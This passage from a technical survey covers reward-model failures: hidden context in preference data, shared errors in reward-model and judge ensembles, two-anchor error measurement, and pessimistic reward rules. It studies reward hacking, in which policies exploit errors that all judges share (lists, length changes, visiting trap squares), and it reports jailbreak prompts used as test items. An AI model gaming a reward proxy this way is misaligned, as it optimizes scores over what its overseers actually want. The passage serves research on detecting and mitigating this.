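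Performance may also fall because raters get tired, their preferences change, or the model of their choices is wrong. Comparing the learner with a more flexible one can help narrow down the cause. If a network trained on the same feedback does better on the anchor than a model with a fixed feature list, the list is probably incomplete. The comparison only works if the network's input contains whatever is missing from the list.

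### Hidden context in comparisons

Reward models for language systems have no feature list to check, but their input can still be incomplete. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines hidden context as anything that affects the feedback but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the rater is, which instruction the rater followed, or something only the rater could see. In the paper's example, a company trains an assistant for college applicants on its customers' feedback. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, but the information matters a great deal to the low-income minority.

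Suppose 80% of users prefer an answer without a certain piece of information by 1 unit, and 20% prefer an answer with it by 10 units. Including the information is better on average, by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units. But the answer that includes it wins only 20% of comparisons, so a Bradley-Terry fit estimates its reward relative to the other answer as ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.39. With 10,000 comparisons the standard error is 0.025, so the fit ranks the two answers in the wrong order with very little statistical uncertainty.

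With more answers, the fit ranks them by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each candidate by how often it beats the others. To see why, let p(a, c) be the share of comparisons between a and c that a wins, across all hidden contexts, and let σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)). If all pairs come up equally often, setting the derivative of the average loss with respect to r(a) to zero gives

Σ σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ p(a, c), summing over all c other than a.

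The right side is the Borda count of a, up to a constant factor. Adding σ(0) = 1/2 to both sides turns the left side into S(r(a)), where S(t) = Σ σ(t − r(c)) is summed over every answer c. S is the same function for all answers and always increases with t, so an answer gets a higher reward exactly when it has a higher Borda count.

If people always choose the answer they prefer, p(a, c) contains no information about how strongly they prefer it. If low-income users had preferred the Pell Grant answer by only 3 units, the comparisons would have been identical, but leaving the information out would have been better on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, even unlimited comparisons cannot recover the ranking by average value. However, the learned ranking still matches the average values if hidden context shifts the value of every answer independently and with the same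 reasonably behaved distribution.

Their proposed method, distributional preference learning, fits a distribution of values to each answer instead of a single number. In one version, answer a has mean μ(a) and standard deviation s(a), and

P(a preferred to b) = Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²)),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. A categorical version spreads probability over a fixed grid of values. A wide distribution means that choices about an answer conflict in ways its text does not explain. This spread is not statistical uncertainty, and it need not shrink however much data comes in. For a whole dataset, the share of variation that the text does explain is

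r² = Var[μ(a)] / (Var[μ(a)] + E[s(a)²]).

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on a dataset from Anthropic. Raters chose the more helpful response in half of the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. The reward model's input did not include which instruction applied. In the mean-and-spread version, r² was 0.89 on the helpful half, 0.77 on the harmless half and 0.53 on both together. In the categorical version, the values were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41.

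They then used jailbreak prompts, written to trick a model into giving a harmful response, and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful response above a safe one.

| Reward model | Training data | Prefers harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpful half | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmless half | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
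| Mean and spread | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, 1% quantile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, 1% quantile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from scoring each response at the 1% quantile of its distribution, which penalizes responses whose ratings differ greatly between the two instructions. Fitting distributions alone did not help.

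The drop in r² is good evidence that the method detects this kind of hidden context. But Siththaranjan and colleagues could compare the mixed data with its two halves, while a developer with a single dataset has only one value and nothing to compare it with. That value can be ambiguous, since 0.53 came from mixed instructions in one version of the method and from a single instruction in the other. The method also works only if some raters acted on the consideration. If they all approve of the restaurant booking because none of them saw the break-in behind it, the spread won't reflect the break-in.

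### Recording who gave the feedback

Later work has extended the Borda result and looked for extra information that would get around it. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, show that the result also applies to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. They emphasize that even with infinite data, the learned ranking depends on which responses the developers happened to compare.

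In one of their examples, two equally common types of user assign rewards to three responses. The first type gives them 6, 1 and 4, and the second gives them 3, 9 and 4. The second response has the highest average reward, 5, compared with 4.5 for the first. DPO ranks the second response above the first if the third makes up 2% of the sampled alternatives, but below it if the third makes up 4%. They find similar reversals in real survey data, including answers from 5,101 people about buying an electric car.

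A developer can look for missing considerations without collecting new labels by reweighting the comparisons, refitting the model and checking whether the ranking changes. If everyone shares one reward function and the choice model is right, the ranking should be stable once there is enough data.

Shirali and colleagues also prove that no method can learn the ranking by average reward from anonymous comparisons, under any continuous model of choice. But if each comparison comes with another by the same person, a developer can estimate how much preferences vary and partly correct for that variation. Even when every type of user gives feedback on every example, any training loss that leads DPO-style methods to the right answer can use only the examples on which all types agree.

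Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, argue that when differences between annotators go unrecorded, feedback must compare three responses at a time rather than two. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) treats conflicting group preferences as separate objectives and looks for policies that cannot be changed to benefit one group without making another worse off. All of this work concerns considerations that at least some annotators expressed.

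### Misjudging what people could have chosen

A choice is informative only relative to the alternatives. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studies what happens when a person chooses from one set of options and the robot assumes another. Suppose w is either 1 or −1 with equal probability, β is 1, and a person picks an option with x = 2. What the robot should conclude depends on what else was available:

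| Alternative to x = 2 | Probability that w = 1 |
|---|---|
| x = 1 | 73% |
| x = −2 | 98% |
| x = 4 | 12% |

If the real alternative was x = 1, a robot that assumes x = −2 becomes overconfident, and one that assumes x = 4 becomes fairly confident of the opposite of what the choice suggests. This can easily happen when a robot has options that people lack, since it may conclude that people don't use those options because they dislike them.

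In the experiments, the robot tended to be overconfident when it considered too few alternatives and underconfident when it considered too many. The harm varied widely, and under some conditions the expected loss was zero because helpful and harmful mistakes balanced out. The worst results came when only the robot had the best option and the person's choice could be the worst one in the robot's set. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* suggests that robots might learn to spot unrealistic combinations of choices and alternatives and check with the person. Misleading confidence looks just like confidence from good data, so a developer should find out which options people actually had before trusting a narrow distribution over rewards.

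### How many queries biased feedback requires

Feedback may also be unreliable only on some inputs, without anyone knowing which. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, a working paper, asks how much data this takes to overcome. A share α of inputs is affected. Two possible worlds have rewards that differ only on those inputs, and γ is the value lost by acting on the wrong world there. Labels on affected inputs favor one action with probability 1/2 + ε, and labels elsewhere contain no information about which world is real. After n inputs, the worst-case expected loss of any learner is at least

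(γ/4) × exp(−n α κ), with κ = 4ε atanh(2ε).

For α = 5% and ε = 0.1, no learner can guarantee a loss below 1% of γ with fewer than about 790 inputs. Gaikwad also shows that a perfect detector of affected inputs would solve the problem. With these numbers, a developer would need about 230 labels on affected inputs and would have to go through about 4,600 inputs to find them.

These bounds apply to labels that favor the better action, but only weakly. But in Gaikwad's setup as written, the labels favor the better action 60% of the time in one world and the worse action 60% of the time in the other. If there are two actions and the better one differs between the worlds, the labels have the same distribution in both, so no number of queries can tell the worlds apart. A detector doesn't help, because finding the affected inputs doesn't reveal whether their labels favor the better or the worse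 action. The developer needs evidence from another source, as with the hidden bit in Young's example.

### Three checks on a feedback dataset

A developer can run the following checks before turning to disagreement between reward models or asking people what is missing.

- Look for structure in the prediction errors. In the regression on x, two independent labels for the same option share the same z, so half their average squared difference estimates the raters' noise alone. Any further variance around the line comes from the options themselves. For comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model can be tested on groups of three responses. In Shirali and colleagues' example, the results against the third response imply that the first should beat the second 55% of the time, but it wins only 50%. With about 900 comparisons of each pair, this gap would reach two standard errors. A wrong curve or a wrong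 model of choice can produce the same misfit.
- Check whether disagreement between annotators is stable. This means recording who gave each answer and repeating some questions. If the 80–20 split over the Pell Grant were pure noise, a user asked twice would give the same answer 68% of the time. If it came from two groups with firm views, users would nearly always repeat themselves. The repeats should come far enough apart that people don't simply remember their answers. Agreement among annotators is weaker evidence, since they may all have missed the same thing.
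- Retrain on growing amounts of feedback and score each version against an anchor. A decline that persists across several random subsets is a reason to stop collecting the same kind of data and look for the wrong assumption. A flat or rising curve is only as reassuring as the anchor, which may omit the same consideration as the feedback.

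## Testing whether reward models share an error

A developer can also look for errors by training several reward models for the same job, called an ensemble, and comparing their scores. Developers often use disagreement within the ensemble as a measure of uncertainty. Many settings of a network's parameters fit a finite set of comparisons about equally well. These settings give similar scores where the data determine the answer, but their scores can differ elsewhere. More data rules out more settings, so disagreement behaves much like the standard error of the slope in the earlier regression on x.

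Reward models in an ensemble can agree closely and still be wrong if they all make the same error, called a shared error. Suppose a developer fits five regressions on x, each to its own 10,000 labels, and scores the option with x = 4 and z = 4. The five predictions lie near 2.0, with a standard deviation of 0.04, while the true value is −4. All five are too high by about 6, so the small spread between them doesn't reveal the error.

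### Splitting the error into two parts

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out what disagreement does and does not measure. They write about judges, a term that covers both reward models and language models prompted to grade responses. Once all judges use a common scale, judge j gives response a the score

r_j(a) = q(a) + b_j + e_j(a).

Here q is the target quality, b_j is an offset shared by all responses to a given prompt, and e_j is an error that varies between responses and averages zero over the responses the generator ordinarily produces. The offsets don't affect which response gets the highest average score, so a search can exploit only the errors e_j.

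In the simplest case, e_j = c + u_j, where c is common to all judges and u_j is specific to judge j. These parts are independent, and every u_j has the same variance. The average score of J judges then has an error of c plus the average of the u_j. Variances of independent terms add, and averaging J independent terms divides their variance by J, so

Var(average error) = Var(c) + Var(u)/J.

Disagreement D is the average squared distance of the judges' scores from their mean. The common part c shifts every score and the mean by the same amount, so it cancels. If the offsets are also the same for all judges, the expected disagreement is

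E[D] = (1 − 1/J) × Var(u).

Disagreement among judges therefore measures only the error that averaging reduces, not the error they share. Their average can be badly wrong even when they agree closely, or reliable even when they disagree widely.

### The effective number of judges

Let σ² = Var(c) + Var(u) be the variance of one judge's error, and let ρ = Var(c)/σ² be the correlation between two judges' errors. The variance of the average error is then

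σ² × (1/J + (1 − 1/J)ρ).

With J independent judges it would be σ²/J. The number of independent judges that would give the same variance is the effective number,

J_eff = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ).

Five judges with an error correlation of 0.6 are equivalent to 5/3.4 = 1.47 independent judges. As J grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, so adding more such judges cannot raise it above 1.67. The table sets σ to 1 and compares the actual spread of the average error with the spread a developer would infer by treating the judges as independent.

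| Judges (ρ = 0.6) | Effective number | Spread inferred from disagreement | Actual spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.25 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 1.47 | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 1.61 | 0.14 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 1.66 | 0.06 | 0.78 |

Adding judges, like adding labels to the regression, shrinks the apparent uncertainty but barely changes the actual error.

### Why the scores cannot reveal the shared part

It might seem that a cleverer analysis of the scores could recover c. Afrin and Shihab prove that none can without further assumptions. Take any function h(a) that averages zero over the generator's responses. Suppose the true quality is q + h instead of q, and every judge's error is e_j − h instead of e_j. Each score is then

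(q + h) + b_j + (e_j − h) = q + b_j + e_j,

exactly as before. Every statistic computed from the scores also stays the same, including the disagreement and the correlations between judges' scores. But the error of the average has changed by h, so the scores cannot show which version is true.

For instance, three judges might score a response at 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1. Its quality may be 2, with errors of at most 0.1, or it may be −4, with errors of 5.9, 6.0 and 6.1. A fourth judge that shared the error would also score it near 2.

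Structural assumptions can narrow the possibilities. Afrin and Shihab point to CARE, which models hidden factors behind judges' scores and recovers them without trusted labels when its assumptions hold. But the scores alone cannot fully confirm those assumptions, for the reason given above. The alternative to relying on them is to use evidence from outside the ensemble.

### How much a search can exploit

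A shared error does the most damage when something searches for it. In best-of-K selection, a generator produces K responses and the system returns the one with the highest ensemble score. Suppose the average error has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance v. For any positive λ, the expected value of the largest of K errors is then at most

(log K)/λ + λv/2.

This is smallest at λ = √(2 log K / v), where it equals √(2v log K). The selected response's error can't exceed the largest error, so the expected amount by which its score overstates its quality is at most

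b + √(2v log K),

where b is the average offset. The K errors don't have to be independent. The expected loss of quality, compared with the best of the K responses, is at most 2√(2v log K).

With σ = 1 and no offset, the bound on the overstatement is as follows.

| Ensemble | v | K = 10 | K = 100 | K = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 1 | 2.15 | 3.03 | 3.72 |
| Five judges, ρ = 0.6 | 0.68 | 1.77 | 2.50 | 3.07 |
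| Unlimited judges, ρ = 0.6 | 0.60 | 1.66 | 2.35 | 2.88 |
| Five independent judges | 0.20 | 0.96 | 1.36 | 1.66 |

The bound grows slowly with K, since squaring K multiplies it by only about 1.4. Actual values can also be well below the bound. In Afrin and Shihab's simulations with normally distributed errors, the average overstatement never exceeded 56% of its bound and the average loss of quality never exceeded 12%.

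The more serious limitation is that v must describe the responses being searched. In the regression example, the error on ordinary options is 3u, which has a standard deviation of 0.6. This gives a bound of about 3.2 for the best of a million ordinary options, but the error on the optimizer's unusual choice is 6. The bound can fail similarly when developers repeatedly train a policy against an ensemble. Afrin and Shihab extend their bounds to searches that react to earlier scores, but only if the errors still average zero and stay light-tailed given everything that came before. They warn that training may break this condition by moving the policy to places where the judges are no longer calibrated.

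### Early experiments with ensembles

Disagreement between reward models can be a weak guide even to ordinary statistical error. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) trained ensembles of reward models on human comparisons of summaries. The models in an ensemble started from the same pretrained language model but differed in the random initialization of their last layer and in their sample of the feedback. Choosing new comparisons where the models disagreed most worked no better than choosing them at random.

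Gleave and Irving replaced the human labels with labels from another reward model, which let them measure each error exactly. The rank correlation between the ensemble members' disagreement and the ensemble's error was 0.25 with three members. The highest correlation was 0.36, with 42 members, and it explains about 13% of the variance. The ensemble's predicted probabilities were still well calibrated on average. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because they shared a pretrained model.

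*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judgment. This model labeled the comparisons used to train much smaller reward models, then scored the responses those models helped select. Ensembles of five smaller models improved the final quality of best-of-K selection by up to about 30% over single reward models, and by up to about 75% when 25% of the labels were flipped at random. With flipped labels, averaging the ensemble's scores alone did not prevent quality from falling under heavy optimization, but penalizing disagreement among its members did.

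Random flips are statistical error, and these results are good evidence that ensembles help with it. They provide little evidence about specification gaps, because the same large model produced the labels and measured success. The small reward models might have shared errors because of their limited size, but a consideration missing from the large model could not have lowered any score.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human feedback and also varied the pretraining. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times per task. The resulting reward models had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test data, but two models from different pretraining runs disagreed on the best of 16 responses more than half the time.

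This diversity helped. On a summarization task, Eisenstein and colleagues compared the responses selected by their largest reward models with those of the original policy. The selected responses won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble that shared a pretraining run, and 90% with an ensemble from five pretraining runs. They then looked by hand for ways in which trained policies had drifted from the feedback data, and found several that every member rewarded:

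- An assistant trained to be helpful gave about half its answers as lists. In the feedback, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists.
- Summaries trained for overall quality doubled in length and copied much more from the source.
- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers.

The last case is the clearest specification gap. The reward models scored whether a summary was consistent with its source, not whether it was informative. Ensembles helped relatively little on this task, even with varied pretraining, probably because every member rewarded the same simple strategy of saying less. The lists are closer to a feature that the feedback never tested. A correct calculation would have given high uncertainty for responses with so many lists, but the ensemble members extrapolated in the same direction. Eisenstein and colleagues note that ensembles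 often estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad examples but underestimate it far from the training data.

### What the members have in common

Reward models can share an error because they were trained on the same noisy labels, even if they aren't missing a consideration. For example, five regressions fitted to the same 100 labels produce the same line, so they show no disagreement even though the slope has a standard error of 0.1. If each is fitted to its own 100 labels, their predictions at x = 4 have a standard deviation of 0.4. Disagreement can reveal only errors whose causes differ between models.

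| What differs between members | Errors that can show up as disagreement | Errors that can remain shared |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning seed | Effects of initialization and data order | Errors from the feedback sample, the pretrained model and the raters |
| Feedback sample | Sampling error in the feedback | Errors from the pretrained model and the raters |
| Pretraining run | Some errors in what the model learned before fine-tuning | Errors from the feedback and the raters |
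| What raters can observe | Considerations that only some raters could judge | Considerations that no rater could judge |

To distinguish sampling error from a specification gap, a developer should train each reward model on a separate sample of feedback. If more feedback makes the models agree more closely but their shared error stays the same size, lack of data is probably not the cause. The error could still have another shared cause, such as a common pretrained model.

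### Current reward models and judges

*RewardUQ* (2026) compares four recent ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty: an ensemble of small networks on top of one language model, an ensemble of lightweight adapters, random dropout of parts of a network, and a Bayesian final layer. Each method gives a response an interval of plausible rewards. A prediction counts as confident when the intervals for two responses do not overlap, and the "confident false" rate is the share of comparisons on which the model is confident and wrong. This rate is useful because a specification gap can produce such errors, provided that the test labels reflect the missing consideration.

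No method was best throughout, and the choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. *RewardUQ* attributes the diminishing returns from larger models to overconfidence. The comparison covers only uncertainty from scarce feedback and does not test what happens when a policy optimizes against the scores.

The Bayesian layer shows how narrow that kind of uncertainty can be. For a response with feature vector f, it reports

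√(fᵀ H⁻¹ f), with H = λI + Σ d dᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix, λ is a constant, and d is the difference between the feature vectors of the two responses in a training comparison. Swapping the winner and the loser changes the sign of d but leaves d dᵀ the same. Reversing every label would therefore leave the reported uncertainty unchanged. The formula measures how much similar data the model has had, whatever the raters preferred.

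Studies of language-model judges measure shared errors more directly by comparing votes with trusted labels. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine judges from seven model families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and treated the majority answer of 100 people as correct. All nine judges agreed on 319 questions and were wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors had been independent, the rate would have been about 0.02%. In each of the three most correlated pairs, the judges came from different companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation. Established methods of combining votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy independent judges would have had.

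More accurate judges can share more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of responses. They averaged 92% accuracy, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.21 among ten less accurate open-weight judges. *SynthAVE* (2026), a paper on labeling products for online shops, reports a similar loss of independence for 21 combinations of models and prompts.

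| Source | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues, open-weight | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, frontier | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

A panel with a high effective number is not necessarily accurate. A mixed panel of eleven frontier and open-weight judges had an effective number of 3.8, but its majority was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less often than the majority of the three frontier judges (93.3%). Hossain and colleagues also show that when errors concentrate in a small group of judges, the average correlation can fall while majority decisions become less reliable. All of these figures count errors relative to the labels, so if the labels and the judges omit the same consideration, the omission doesn't count as an error and the effective number comes out too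 high.

Afrin and Shihab's own audits add a search for high-scoring answers. Four reward models from three families had an effective number of about 1.5, measured against a reward model from a fourth family. In a later audit, five reward models each scored 32 attempts at school mathematics problems, and an exact check of the final answer determined whether each attempt was correct. Averaging all five scores selected a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than using a single reward model, and it reduced the overstatement of quality. No more elaborate way of combining the scores clearly selected better answers than the plain average. The average picked a correct answer on only 10% of the test problems, although about 37% had one among the 32 attempts. These results may not carry over to stronger systems, because the generator was very weak and solved only about 3% of items.

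### Measuring the shared error with two anchors

Since the scores cannot reveal a shared error, a developer needs an anchor, an independent measure of quality. An anchor has noise of its own. If it reports q + η, with η independent of the judges' errors, then the ensemble's error relative to the anchor has variance

Var(average error) + Var(η).

The anchor's noise enters every judge's measured error equally, so it looks exactly like a shared error. A second anchor with independent noise makes it possible to remove this effect. If the two anchors have noise η₁ and η₂, the ensemble's measured errors are (average error − η₁) and (average error − η₂). Their covariance is Var(average error), because the average error is the only term they share.

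In the regression example, the raters' noise has a variance of 0.64 and the ensemble's error on ordinary options has a variance of 0.36. With one rater as the anchor, a developer would measure 1.00, the sum of the two. The covariance across two independent raters gives 0.36. The earlier check with repeated labels uses the same idea. In Afrin and Shihab's simulation, the true variance was 0.625. As they added noise, the single-anchor estimate rose to 1.63, while the two-anchor estimate stayed within 0.004 of the true value.

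A test of an actual system could go as follows.

1. Run the search or training method that the system will really use. For each prompt, keep the response with the highest ensemble score and one drawn at random from the ordinary candidates.
2. Get judgments of both responses from two anchors that work in different ways, such as a program that checks the result and people who can inspect everything the system did. Neither anchor should have helped train the ensemble or select the responses. Put all scores on a common scale, or differences in units will look like errors.
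3. Subtract the anchor's preference for the selected response from the ensemble's preference for it, and average over prompts. This estimates how much selection inflates the score. One unbiased anchor is enough here because its noise averages out. With the raters' noise from the example, it adds only about 0.11 to the standard error over 100 prompts.
4. To estimate the variance of the ensemble's error, draw two ordinary responses to each prompt. For each anchor, take the difference between the responses in (ensemble score − anchor score). Multiply the two differences, halve the product, and average over prompts. Taking differences removes the offsets.
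5. Repeat with a stronger search, and again after retraining on more feedback.

Measuring the selected responses matters because random ones may not reveal the error. In the regression example, an ordinary option's score is unrelated to its error, so choosing the best of 100 ordinary options would show no overstatement on average. The error of 6 would appear only once the search reached unusual combinations of x and z.

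The variance estimate is more useful as a rough measure than as a guarantee. On the mathematics problems, Afrin and Shihab tried to turn it into a guaranteed bound using 80 pairs of responses. The median estimate was 0.017, but the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, so the bound was uninformative in all 855 cases they examined. They calculate that a useful bound would need about 100,000 pairs.

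Finding independent anchors is harder than doing the arithmetic. A larger reward model is a common choice, but it may have learned from the same feedback. For example, *UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) proposes merging several experts into one reward model and measures success partly with a larger reward model trained on the same preference data. The larger model can expose errors that come from the smaller model's size or training, but probably not errors that come from omissions in the data. Eisenstein and colleagues had direct evidence of this problem. They detected more reward hacking when they switched from an evaluator trained on the same feedback to one that was not.

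Using different model families is no guarantee either. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families as anchors. The models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. On these prompts, the estimated quality loss was 4.0 with one anchor and 7.3 with the other, and no exact check could determine which was closer to the target.

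### When both anchors omit the same consideration

The two-anchor method fails if the anchors share an error. Suppose they report q + g + η₁ and q + g + η₂, where g is an error common to both. The covariance then estimates

Var(average error − g).

If the reviewers and the ensemble make the same error g, it cancels out of the measurement. In the regression example, two groups of reviewers who know only x would both value an option at about 0.5x. On ordinary options, the measured shared error would then be 0 instead of 0.36. On the optimizer's choice, both groups would report about 2, as the ensemble does, although the true value is −4. Hiring more reviewers who know only x would make the result more precise without correcting it.

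The anchors can also be wrong. If the ensemble accounts for security and both anchors ignore it, the ensemble's correct judgments look like errors. A developer who then trained the ensemble to match the anchors would remove a consideration it should have kept.

No calculation on the scores and anchor readings can rule out an omission shared by the anchors, because the proof about judges applies equally to them. The developer has to ask what each anchor can observe. In the restaurant booking example, two satisfied users would not be enough, since neither saw the break-in. The restaurant's records, or a complaint from the customer who lost the reservation, could reveal it.

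## Judging methods that penalize uncertain rewards

Measuring a shared error requires anchors, which are hard to obtain. Many developers instead build the reward model's uncertainty into the objective. Pessimism in reinforcement learning means scoring an option below its estimated value because the estimate is uncertain. If uncertainty is high wherever a consideration is missing, a pessimistic system will avoid the harm even though nobody knows what is missing. Whether pessimism helps with specification gaps depends almost entirely on whether uncertainty is high in those places.

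### Three rules from one formula

Coste and colleagues compared three ways of turning an ensemble's scores into a single reward:

- the mean of the scores
- the lowest score, from the worst member
- the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores, where λ is a constant the developer chooses.

If one member of the ensemble scores a response far too high, it can raise the mean enough for a policy to exploit, so the mean is not pessimistic. Using the lowest score prevents this as long as at least one member does not overestimate the true reward.

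Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula. They describe the reward of a response by a probability distribution p, such as equal weight on each ensemble member's score. An imaginary adversary replaces p with another distribution Q to make the expected reward low, but pays a cost that grows with the KL divergence between them. The pessimistic reward is

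min over Q of { E_Q[r] + β × KL(Q ‖ p) }.

To find the minimum, let Z = E_p[exp(−r/β)] and define Q*(r) = p(r) exp(−r/β) / Z. This is p tilted toward low rewards. Writing out the KL divergence shows that, for every Q,

E_Q[r] + β × KL(Q ‖ p) = β × KL(Q ‖ Q*) − β log Z.

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The adversary therefore chooses Q*, and the pessimistic reward is

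−β log E_p[exp(−r/β)].

When β is very large, tilting costs too much and the formula gives the mean. As β approaches 0, tilting becomes free, the adversary puts all its weight on the lowest reward that p allows, and the formula gives the worst member's score. If p is a normal distribution, the formula equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, which is the variance rule with λ = 1/(2β). (Economists use the same penalty to express doubt about a probability model.)

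Hahami and colleagues set β by default to the coefficient on RLHF's existing KL penalty, so that λ is no longer a free choice. They recommend the variance rule for small ensembles, although a variance estimated from five members has a relative error of about 71%.

Whether uncertainty lowers or raises a response's score is also a choice. Hahami and colleagues show that a Bayesian derivation, which treats exp(r/β) as the probability that a response is optimal, leads to β log E_p[exp(r/β)], which raises the score of an uncertain response. The penalty therefore comes from assuming an adversary, not from having a distribution over rewards.

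### Rewards the adversary cannot use

KL(Q ‖ p) is infinite whenever Q assigns positive probability to a reward that has zero probability under p, so the adversary can only reweight rewards that p already includes, however small β is.

In the running example, an option with x = 4 and z = 4 is worth −4. Suppose one ensemble has five models that all lack z and predict 1.95, 1.98, 2.00, 2.03 and 2.06. A second ensemble has ten models. Eight lack z and predict 2, while two include z and predict −4. The table uses β = 0.1.

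| Rule | Five models without z | Ten models, two with z |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| Exact formula | 2.00 | −3.84 |
| Mean − variance/(2β) | 1.99 | −31.2 |
| Lowest score | 1.95 | −4.00 |
| True value | −4 | −4 |

With the second ensemble, pessimism works well. Most of the models are wrong, but the two that include z are enough for every rule except the mean to reject the option in favor of an ordinary one worth 0. The variance rule overshoots because the scores have two peaks and are far from normal. Hahami and colleagues warn that its estimate can fall below the lowest score, which no reweighting of the ensemble can justify.

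With the first ensemble, no rule gives a score below 1.95. Hahami and colleagues recommend using the lowest score when the reward model may be "arbitrarily wrong in some direction", but this corrects for an error only up to the gap between the ensemble's mean and its lowest score. Here that gap is 0.05 and the error is 6.

Fitting a normal distribution to the five scores does not help much. It gives −4 a positive probability density, but −4 lies about 140 standard deviations below the mean. Moving the mean that far would incur a penalty of about 985 and lower the reward by only 6, so the adversary moves it by about 0.02.

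A developer could also raise λ. With 10,000 labels, the variance of a prediction is 0.0001x², so the variance rule scores an option at 0.5x − 0.0001λx². At λ = 1,250 this score is highest at x = 2, so the planner no longer chooses x = 4. But the rule gives all options with x = 2 the same score whatever the value of λ, so it cannot separate one with z = 3, which is worth 4 − 9 = −5, from the ordinary ones, which are worth 1 on average.

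Some newer methods use wider intervals than an ensemble gives. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) calibrates prediction intervals on held-out rewards and treats their width as noise when updating the policy. These intervals cover variation in individual rewards as well as uncertainty about the model. In the running example, an interval that covers 90% of ordinary labels at x = 4 would run from about 0.4 to 3.6. This range covers the usual variation in z but not the variation an optimizer can find.

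### Discounting rewards when annotators disagree

If the models share an omission, disagreement among people might still reveal it. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, combines both signals. The agent keeps five estimates of each action's long-run value, with mean μ and standard deviation σ_m. Simulated annotators also score each action, and σ_h is the standard deviation of their scores. With Singha's main settings, the agent ranks actions by

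J = μ / (1 + σ_m + σ_h).

Singha states the assumption behind this, which is that the expected gap between proxy and true reward is at most f(σ_m, σ_h), for some function f that increases with both. A large enough f can make this true of the running example, but the bound then gives little information. The option with x = 4 and z = 4 has an error of 6. An ordinary option with x = 4 and z = 2 has the same predicted value, the same σ_m and equally noisy raters, but an error of 0. Any f that covers the first option also allows an error of 6 for the second, so the bound gives no reason to avoid one rather than the other.

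The formula divides the estimate by a positive number, so it can never make a positive estimate negative. Singha presents this as an advantage for stable learning, but it also limits the penalty. With σ_m = 0.04 and σ_h = 0.8, the bad option scores 2/1.84 = 1.09, and it would still beat an option with an estimate of 0 however much the annotators disagreed.

The main experiments use a grid where each step subtracts 0.1 from the reward, the goal adds 10, and trap squares add 4, although the true objective penalizes traps. On a 10 × 10 grid with three traps, Singha's agent visited traps 274 times in the last 100 episodes. DQN, a standard reinforcement learning method, visited them about 4,290 times. This difference is the reported 93.6% reduction in reward hacking. Three established methods that are conservative in other ways did no better than DQN.

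However, Singha's simulation largely builds in this assumption by making annotators disagree most on traps, where the proxy is wrong. Each annotator reports the true reward plus random noise. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 everywhere for one annotator and 0.3 everywhere for another. For the third, it is 0.2 on ordinary squares and 1.0 on traps. σ_h is therefore typically about 0.22 on ordinary squares and 0.61 on traps, so a high σ_h marks the traps.

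Real annotators may instead agree about a bad option. If raters in the running example judged the bad option itself, they would all give it scores near −4, with no more disagreement than usual. Their average score would reveal the problem, but the method uses only the spread. If they all overlooked z, neither the average nor the spread would reveal the problem.

Singha also tested each part of the method separately. The three versions without discounting averaged between 13.5 and 16.2 trap visits. Agents that discounted using only model disagreement (σ_m) made 4, and those that also used the signal built into the simulation (σ_h) made almost none. Singha reports that σ_m tends to fall as the agent becomes familiar with its surroundings, while σ_h stays high at the trap and prevents a relapse.

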